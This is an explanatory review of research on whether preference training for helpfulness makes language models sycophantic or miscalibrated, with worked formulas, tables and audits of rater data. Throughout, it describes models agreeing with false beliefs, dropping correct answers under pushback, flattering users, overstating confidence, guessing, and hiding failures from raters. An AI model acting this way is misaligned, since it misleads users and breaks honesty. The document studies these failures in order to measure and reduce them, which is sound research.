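# Does self-improvement on helpfulness make language models more sycophantic or less calibrated?

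## What self-improvement on helpfulness is and which side effects are in question

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Right after pretraining on web pages, books and code, it continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, and much of this training uses preferences. The model writes several answers, a judge picks the best one, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. The judge may be a person, another model or the model itself.

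Answers that win such comparisons are mostly more helpful, but a judge may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user or sounds sure. Sycophancy means agreeing with, giving way to or flattering a user when the facts or sound judgment call for something else. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Sycophancy drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Experiments are needed to determine whether training for helpfulness produces sycophancy and whether it also damages calibration.

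### One round of preference training

Suppose a user writes, "Here is my plan for a café. I think it will break even in the second month. What do you think?" The model produces two answers. One praises the plan and suggests a loyalty card, while the other points out that the plan leaves out the rent. A judge picks one of them. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the chosen one more probable and answers like the rejected one less probable, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. The update contains no record of why the judge chose an answer, so if the judge picked the praise, training can reinforce anything that set that answer apart, including its warmth, its length and its failure to mention the rent.

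Several methods carry out this cycle or parts of it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first: the model learns to imitate example answers, with no comparison between better and worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then works through an intermediary, a reward model, which learns from many human comparisons to give any response a score. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

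σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the assistant then learns to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The KL term measures how far the trained model's answers have drifted from the starting model's, and it limits that drift. A smaller β lets training push harder toward high-reward answers, and this push is called optimization pressure.

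Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It takes pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, again measured against the starting model. GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them and reinforces those above the group's average. Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged. It samples N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats N as another measure of optimization pressure, because a larger N selects for more extreme high rewards.

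Developers usually report success as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare answers from two successive versions of their model on 256 prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. The newer version won 55.5% of the comparisons and lost 11.7%. This result doesn't measure whether the newer version had become more likely to endorse a user's mistake.

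### Where the judgments come from

Developers get human judgments by paying crowdworkers to choose between responses or by collecting votes from users of a chat site. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model supplies the preferences, often by judging responses against written criteria. Yuan and colleagues instead prompted the model being trained to score its own answers out of five. They paired the best answers with the worst, trained the model on those pairs and repeated the process.

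Only this last arrangement, in which the model judges its own answers, is self-improvement in the strict sense. The standard comes from the model being trained and changes as it trains, whereas human raters or a separate judge provide an outside standard, and ordinary RLHF keeps the reward model frozen while the assistant trains. A self-judging model that favors flattering answers may therefore both write and reward them. The term is often used more loosely. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) groups RLAIF and self-rewarding training together as ways for language models to become their own reward models.

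Evidence from human and outside AI judges still bears on the strict case, because DPO trains on a chosen and a rejected answer in the same way whoever chose between them. Human preferences also influenced the self-judging model's judgments from the start, since Yuan and colleagues first trained it on human-written examples and taught it to judge using evaluations that agreed with human rankings. Their scoring prompt rewards relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but has no separate point for factual accuracy or admitting doubt. An outside judge using the same prompt would have the same gap. The evidence does not carry over to behavior across rounds, because a judge that changes with each round could amplify or reduce a bias.

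### Four kinds of sycophancy

The plainest kind of sycophancy is agreement with a false claim, as when a user writes that Nice is the capital of France and the model agrees. Agreeing with people is usually right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Establishing a failure requires two separate labels from its grader: one places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and the other classifies the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on.

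A model can also fail by leaving a user's mistake uncorrected. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked assistants to analyze poems that the user had attributed to the wrong poet. One assistant followed the user in treating John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's, although it correctly named Donne when asked who wrote the poem. Asking this separately distinguishes sycophancy from ignorance. For the same reason, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) analyzes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

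Capitulation means dropping a correct answer after the user objects. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user expresses doubt and asks if it is sure, without offering evidence, GPT-4 apologizes and switches to India. If it had switched from India to China after the same objection, the change would have been a correction. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, criticize the usual "flip rate" for counting both kinds of change alike.

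*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines opinion mirroring as a shift from a neutral position to endorsing the user's opinion as the model's own. For example, a model might lay out the arguments about rent control without taking a side, then say it opposes rent control after the user expresses a strong dislike of it. A test of factual accuracy would miss opinion mirroring because it concerns questions with no settled answer.

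Social sycophancy protects the user's self-image. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to be broke to a girlfriend of two years. GPT-4o excused the user and attributed the deception to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model can add this kind of flattery without changing its underlying judgment.

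### Sounding sure and being right

The remaining side effects can occur even when the user has expressed no opinion. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened and the model answers "probably 1932, but I am not sure". If training removes "probably" and "I am not sure", the model has lost hedging. If the answer becomes "It definitely opened in 1932", the model has also taken on a confident tone. Neither change is an error in itself, and if the model is nearly always right about bridges, the answer without hedges is better. Miscalibration shows only across many answers, for example when the model claims 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time. A factual error is a wrong answer, such as 1932 for a bridge that opened in 1937.

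Hedging can also be a fault. Cheng and colleagues count vague advice as a form of social sycophancy when it replaces a clear statement that the user would not enjoy. Less hedging after training might therefore mean that the model understates its uncertainty, or that it gives less evasive answers. Counting the word "perhaps" cannot distinguish the two.

Two scores for confidence recur throughout the literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

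ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence each and six are right, the answers fall into one bin and the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. Because ECE uses the absolute difference, a model that gives 30% confidence and is right 60% of the time also scores 0.3. A rise in ECE alone therefore does not show that a model has become overconfident.

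AUROC measures something else: the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If all ten carry 90%, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Two variations on the example show how far the scores can diverge:

| Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
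|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.37 (two bins) | 1.0 |

The model that always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The model in the bottom row gives every correct answer higher confidence than every wrong one, but its confidence in the wrong ones is far too high.

Both scores also depend on how researchers measure confidence. They may ask the model to state a number (verbalized confidence), read off the probability it assigned to its own answer, or ask it whether the answer is true and take the probability of "true". *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared these measures on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One more user message lowered the ECE for verbalized confidence, raised it for the answer's probability, and left it about the same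 for the true-or-false question. A report that training "worsened calibration" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which measure the researchers used.

### The side effects can move independently

If the model in the ten-answer example never changed an answer, however hard the user pushed, its ECE would still be 0.3. Resistance to pushback and calibration are separate properties, and a training method could improve one while harming the other.

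Measurements of real models also suggest this. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and challenged every answer. They also asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, then averaged these ratings over the questions, counting a rating as negative if the answer was wrong.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost to "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost to "You are wrong!" | Confidence score |
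|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 | +69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 | +42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 | +39.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 | −8.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong. Its stated confidence was still informative. A model with 131 right answers that claimed 100% confidence every time would score only +31, so Claude must have stated higher confidence on its right answers than on its wrong ones. Llama-4-Scout kept most of its few right answers, and Saadat and Nemzer read its negative score as systematic overconfidence. The score alone doesn't show overconfidence, because it also depends on accuracy. A model with 73 right answers that stated 36.5% confidence each time would have an ECE of zero and still score −9.9, slightly below Llama's score. It is safer to conclude that Claude's informative confidence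 did not stop it from capitulating.

The same model can also be overconfident at one point and too easily swayed at another. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview grew more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, yet gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it.

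A model can be prone to one kind of sycophancy and much less prone to another, a difference that a single sycophancy score would hide. Huang and Zhang gave models short moral vignettes and then either stated the opposite opinion or merely disputed the model's verdict. Across ten models, the susceptibility rankings for opinions and disputes were almost unrelated (an average correlation of −0.01). GPT-5-mini moved by 38 percentage points under a fairly confident opinion and by 5 under a mild dispute.

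Training can also separate the effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a standard reward model. The model's stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. When they added a penalty for long answers, stated confidence rose and accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended quiz questions) fell. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so checking only MMLU would have missed these changes.

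### A change, not a level

Most published figures on sycophancy describe released models, but the question here is how much training for helpfulness changes each side effect compared with the same model before that training. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues take a set of prompts in which the user signals a false belief, define S as the average rate at which a model endorses that belief, and ask whether S(trained model) exceeds S(starting model). The same comparison works for capitulation, ECE or the rate of factual errors.

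A high level of sycophancy in a released assistant does not show that preference training increased it. The starting model may have agreed just as often, and the context also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any training, by placing a matching user profile before the question. Preference training may also have increased sycophancy in an assistant that shows little of it, if the starting model showed even less.

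The right comparison is between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at successive training stages. For the open model OLMo-3-7B, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled between the SFT and DPO versions. This is a change in the sense meant here, though a change between stages can come from the particular data used rather than from preference training itself.

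*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a starting model with two fine-tuned copies, one trained on neutral material and the other trained with GRPO to agree with planted wrong answers. The neutral copy serves as a control, showing how much fine-tuning of any sort changes calibration. Because the experiment rewarded agreement directly, it can show what happens once a reward favors sycophancy, but it leaves open whether a judge looking for helpful answers would favor sycophancy.

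## Why optimizing for approval could raise agreement and confidence

Training for helpfulness could make a model more flattering or overconfident even though nobody tells the judges to reward these traits. Judges may give slightly higher scores to agreeable answers, and they often cannot tell whether a confident answer is right. A model that rewards itself may also become more confident without learning anything. These arguments all assume idealized conditions that real training may not meet.

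### How training reweights the starting model

In the RLHF formula given earlier, β was the weight on the KL penalty. Shapira and colleagues write that weight as 1/β instead, so from here on a larger β means more optimization pressure. A model that maximizes the formula exactly gives each answer

new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealized form, training invents no answers. It multiplies the probability of each answer the starting model could already give by a factor that grows with the reward.

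Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. The reward model gives every agreeing answer 1 and every correction 0, and β is 1. Agreement then has a weight of 0.3 × e, or about 0.82, while correction keeps its 0.7, so the trained model agrees 0.82 ÷ 1.52, or about 54%, of the time. With β = 2 it agrees 76% of the time, and with β = 3, 90%. The procedure itself doesn't favor sycophancy, since the same training at β = 1 lowers agreement to 14% if the reward model instead gives corrections 1 and agreement 0.

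Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for any behavior g that one can score in an answer, whether agreement, hedging or a false statement:

change in the behavior = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) ÷ Z.

The covariance runs over the starting model's own answers, so a behavior grows exactly when it tends to occur in the answers with large exponential weights. For a behavior that an answer either shows or does not show, the formula becomes

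change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z,

where p is the behavior's starting share, m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among answers that show it, and m₀ is the average among the rest. In the example this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 ÷ 1.52 = 0.24, the rise from 30% to 54%.

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees with the false belief half the time, and it approaches zero as that share nears 0% or 100%. If the model starts at 1%, training at β = 1 raises its agreement to only 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly disappears when a model is confident in what it knows regardless of the user's view. But at β = 5 the same 1% grows to 60%, and only a starting share of exactly zero is safe at every value of β.

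Under weak pressure, the change in agreement is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting), so agreement rises if agreeing answers get a higher average reward. Under strong pressure, the averages can mislead because the exponential gives much more weight to a few very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while 19 in 20 corrections get 0 and the twentieth, a superb one, gets 3. The average reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.15 for correcting. Agreement rises from 30% to 37% at β = 1, but falls to 13% at β = 2 because the superb corrections then carry most of the weight. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high rewards could make agreement fall under weak pressure but rise under strong pressure. A lightly trained model may therefore be a poor guide to how a heavily trained one will behave.

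Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, with ranks in place of exponential weights. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Then

change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Only the order of the scores matters, so a flattering answer that scores slightly higher than a correction gains as much as one that scores much higher. If every agreeing answer outranks every correction, the selected answer agrees whenever at least one of the N samples does. The 30% agreement rate in the example then rises to 51% with two samples, 76% with four and 94% with eight.

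### Where the reward gap comes from

Optimization can amplify a reward gap but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the comparisons used to train the reward model. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correction, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average these values across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, this average equals the mean reward gap.

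The one-point gap in the example therefore corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. If they choose it only 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2, and agreement rises from 30% to 34% at β = 1. Under heavier optimization, at β = 5, the same 0.2 gap raises agreement to 54%, as much as the one-point gap does at β = 1.

Raters can choose agreement most of the time without producing a gap in its favor. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, and weak optimization would reduce sycophancy. When raters' preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the learned reward can also favor correction even though the average log-odds favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case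 with four answers.

Raters might favor agreement because a supportive answer seems kinder, even if they do not share the user's belief. They might also share the user's misconception, and this effect should be strongest when raters wrote the prompts themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that data from such raters, such as users' votes on their own conversations, makes models more sycophantic than data from independent raters, such as crowdworkers.

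They also say their analysis supports using feedback from written rules or other models, which might avoid the biases of human raters. The mathematics doesn't favor AI judges, though, because one that leans toward agreement produces the same gap as a human who does. Shapira and colleagues found the gap in real reward models on roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tested, and best-of-N sampling then shifted agreement in the predicted direction.

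Their remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, log(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ β).

In the example, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage of the agreeing answers and keeps agreement at 30%. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result, so it preserves the other effects of training as much as possible. The penalty doesn't reduce agreement below the original 30%. It also requires a detector that can identify both agreement and user errors, and training could exploit cases the detector misses, such as answers that endorse a belief through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but did not train a model with it.

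The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization. It also assumes that training can adjust the answers to each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Rewarding agreement with users who are right might also make the model agree with users who are wrong. The covariance on false-belief prompts would not reflect this effect, so a model could become more sycophantic even on prompts where the reward favors correction.

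### Why approval does not reward honest confidence

The covariance theorem also applies to hedging. If hedged answers receive less reward, training removes hedges. Whether this harms calibration depends on which level of stated confidence receives the most reward. Statisticians have long tested for this by checking whether a scoring rule is proper. A scoring rule gives forecasters points based on their stated confidence and whether the forecast came true. It is proper if forecasters expect to score highest by stating the probability they actually believe.

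The Brier score is the standard example. It charges (c − outcome)², where c is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected charge is

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²,

which is lowest at c = p. With a 60% chance of being right, saying "60%" costs 0.24 on average and saying "100%" costs 0.40. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers rewards that combine a bonus for correctness with a charge for misstated confidence, and proves that the best stated confidence equals the true probability exactly when the charge comes from a proper scoring rule.

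Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same kind of reward by imagining users with every possible tolerance for error. The model answers only when its stated confidence reaches a user's threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly, the average reward is one point for correctness minus the Brier penalty, so honest confidence serves both cautious and adventurous users.

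A judge who picks the more helpful of two answers applies no such rule. A toy model with invented numbers shows what can happen instead. Suppose confidence c earns a × c in approval because sure answers sound competent. If the answer is wrong, the judge notices with probability d and takes off b × c. The expected approval is then

c × [a − (1 − p) × d × b].

This is linear in c, so the confidence that maximizes it is always either zero or full. Full confidence is best whenever p is above 1 − a ÷ (d × b). With a = 1 and b = 4, a judge who notices 30% of errors rewards full confidence in any answer with more than a 17% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 50% if the judge notices half the errors, and to 75% if the judge notices all of them. Below a detection rate of 25%, full confidence is best even for answers that are sure to be wrong.

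In this toy model, better fact-checking reduces bluffing but does not produce calibration. Even when the judge catches every error, a language model that is 80% sure does best by claiming certainty, and one that is 70% sure does best by claiming no confidence at all. Some real judges may dislike an overbearing tone, which makes *a* negative, and so reward hedging even in correct answers. The toy model shows only that approval can favor overconfidence without anyone wanting it. How strongly it does so depends on the judge's taste for confidence and ability to catch errors.

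*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a more general proof of the role of unnoticed errors, for RLHF with raters who see only part of what happened. If the model these raters judge best is not among the truly best models, it must have at least one of two faults compared with a model that is. It may lead raters to overestimate its work more ("deceptive inflation"), for example by hiding a failed step. It may also sacrifice real quality so that raters underestimate its work less ("overjustification"), for example by wasting effort on displaying its good work.

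### Guessing when unsure

Even a grader that always knows the right answer can encourage falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for an error, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points.

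Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, much as a judge of helpfulness does. The researchers suspect that "I don't know" would still score lower under its rubric than a "fair" answer that contains a fabrication.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, demonstrates this incentive by testing four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one test, a safeguard had the model answer twice and decline if the two responses disagreed. This reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how errors and abstentions would count, the safeguard raised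 every model's score. With an error penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

This argument covers benchmarks and training rewards that grade answers as right or wrong. It applies to helpfulness training only if the judge also treats "I don't know" as a failure. A judge who catches falsehoods would have the opposite effect. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF, RLAIF and DPO have reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

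Guessing is also different from sounding sure, and a grader who checks only the year gives "probably 1932" and "definitely 1932" the same mark. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that a reward for correctness alone is not biased toward overconfidence or underconfidence, because it does not depend on stated confidence.

A reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one can ruin the calibration of a model's token probabilities even if it leaves its verbalized confidence unchanged. Suppose a model gives option A 60% and option B 40% on a set of questions, and A is right 60% of the time. If the model samples its answers, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always chooses A, it is right 60% of the time. As *SanSi* (2026) explains, the reward is highest on average when the model puts all its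 probability on one option. Training on that reward therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a broader claim in *Know When You're Wrong*. SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its examples, so if 60% of them give A, the optimal probability for A is 60%. GRPO and DPO raise the probability of preferred answers relative to others without tying it to any frequency. Xie and colleagues argue that even a slight advantage therefore pushes the model toward certainty. A KL penalty limits this effect. In the A-or-B example, the optimal probability for A with the penalty is about 65% at β = 1 and 92% at β = 10. SFT gives good calibration only if its examples represent the questions the model will face.

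Some loss of calibration can be desirable. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a pretrained model spreads its probability over many dates, as a good predictor of text should, and most of the dates it produces are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of a model that matches its training text in this way. To avoid these errors, the model must stop matching the text so closely, for example by answering "I don't know" whenever the fact was missing from its training. A worse match with the training text is therefore not proof of harm unless errors also rise.

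### When the model rewards its most probable answers

A self-judging model raises a further possibility, because its reward may simply reflect how sure it already is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study the simplest case, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Putting this reward into the reweighting formula gives

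new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(β × log starting probability) = starting probability^(1+β).

Each round raises the distribution to a power and rescales it, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities before rescaling. The table shows the A-or-B questions over three rounds, with the latest model providing the reward each time.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
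|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy of the top answer | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy when sampling | 52% | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| ECE for the top answer | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The model has learned nothing new about the questions, but its probability for the top answer has risen from 60% to 96%. The same change improves its sampled answers, because the model now gives its best guess more consistently. AUROC would not detect the damage to calibration on two-option questions like these, since squaring the probabilities never changes which of two questions has the more confident answer.

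Sharpening makes a model's most probable response even more probable, so its effect on agreement depends on the starting model. If a model has one way to agree with a false belief and one way to correct it, and starts by agreeing 30% of the time, agreement falls to 16% after one round and 3% after two. If the same model starts by agreeing 60% of the time, agreement rises to 96% after three rounds.

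Wording complicates this, because the reward applies to whole responses. Suppose a model answers "1932" 30% of the time and gives each of four hedged versions of that answer 17.5% of the time. It hedges 70% of the time, but its most probable single response is the bare "1932". Three rounds of squaring these probabilities reduce the hedged share to 58%, 32% and then 5%. Sharpening can therefore remove hedges from a model that usually hedges, simply because it words them in different ways.

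The argument for sharpening concerns long answers. A model that produces text one token at a time may never find the complete response to which it assigns the highest probability. Finding that response can be computationally hard, even though scoring a given one is easy. If probable responses are also more often correct, training on them makes it easier for the model to use what it already knows. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question, kept the most probable and often got higher accuracy than by taking the most probable token at each step. On a set of mathematics problems, correct solutions from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini had noticeably higher probabilities than wrong ones. Accuracy can therefore rise in practice, unlike in the table, and calibration suffers if confidence rises faster.

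### What the convergence proof guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to repeated rounds with limited data. They start from κ, which is 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer, averaged over prompts. A model that assigns its top answer a probability of 60% on every prompt has a κ of about 1.7. Long answers make κ much larger. If the model assigns each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the complete answer has a probability of about 0.5%, which gives a κ of about 194.

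A single round can fail when κ is large. For some hard problems, Fu and colleagues prove that any self-rewarding method trained on n samples leaves the top answer at 50% or less on a share of prompts of at least about √(κ ÷ n). Repeated rounds overcome this. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

1 ÷ (γδ√n) × [1 ÷ √c + √κ₀ ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

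leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here κ₀ is the starting model's κ, c is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its top answer to any prompt, and γ is the smallest lead of a top answer over the runner-up, measured in log-probability. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with each round, so a hesitant starting model soon stops mattering. What remains falls in proportion to 1 ÷ √n as the number of samples per round grows.

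The theorem shows that repeated self-training can stabilize where one round would fail, which counts in the loop's favor. But its "top answer" is the one to which the final model assigns the highest probability, and no term in the bound measures truth or a user's interests. The theorem therefore doesn't support Fu and colleagues' description of the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. They also write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". If the starting model's most probable response to a bad business plan is praise, the loop can converge on praise.

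The guarantee implies that training can make a model overconfident. With δ = 0.05 and enough data, the model ends up giving its top answer a probability above 95% on nearly every prompt. If those answers are right only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident by at least 35 percentage points. However, the proof depends on strong assumptions, including that c and γ stay above zero in every round and that the KL penalty weakens as the number of samples grows.

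The self-judging loop of Yuan and colleagues falls outside both analyses because their model judges answers against written criteria. Such a judge can score an improbable answer above a probable one, so the loop can move from the starting model's most probable answer toward a truer or more flattering one. The covariance formula still gives the idealized direction of each round, with that round's scores as the reward. If each round's KL penalty measures drift only from the latest model, drift from the starting model can accumulate. If the scores also favor agreement by one point in every round, the 30% in the first example becomes 54%, 76% and then 90%.

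## What human raters, reward models and AI judges reward

Optimization can only amplify a preference already present in the judgments, so researchers have tested for one directly, without training a model. They take pairs of answers that differ in how much they agree with the user or how confident they sound, and record which one a person, a reward model or an AI judge prefers. People favor agreement only slightly on average, though much more in some settings than in others. Reward models and AI judges penalize expressions of doubt more clearly than people do.

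### Human raters and agreement

Sharma and colleagues carried out an early audit in 2023. They sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature mattered:

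probability that A wins = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if response A shows more of the feature, −1 if response B does, and 0 if both show it equally. Each α is a learned weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

In the regression, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors that a response would be preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful responses were also preferred more often. The regression treated matching a user's correct belief the same as matching a mistaken one.

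Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and paired a correction explaining each mistake with a response that convincingly endorsed it. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. Each endorsement was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence that people struggle to spot a well-written falsehood than that they like hearing their own views repeated.

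### Checking whether the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a language-model grader that distinguishes inappropriate agreement from other agreement, which the 2023 regression did not do. The grader rates how agreeable a response is and separately flags inappropriate agreement if the response fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. Praise for a sound plan raises the rating without triggering the flag.

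Three of the researchers labeled 299 responses, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of them. It did about as well on 99 other examples that five experts labeled. The three researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their labels, so the grader might match independent raters less often.

The team applied the grader to three collections of human judgments. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers act as the user. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website who compare answers from two models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries choose among four responses, which the team split into pairs. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

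| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Leaving out the ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Two other grading models found gaps in the same direction. But these averages mix warranted and unwarranted agreement, and the picture changes when the claims are separated by validity:

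| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF well, where the gap nearly disappears for invalid moral claims. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because voters there favored validation more for invalid moral claims, which call for correction, than for any other category the team reports. Even so, preferred responses in Chatbot Arena were only slightly more likely overall to be flagged for inappropriate agreement.

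The contrast fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do. It can't confirm the conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their instructions, their mix of claims and the models that wrote the responses. The gap is also larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3% versus 7.8%) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9% versus 12.5%). A general human preference for flattery would not easily explain both differences.

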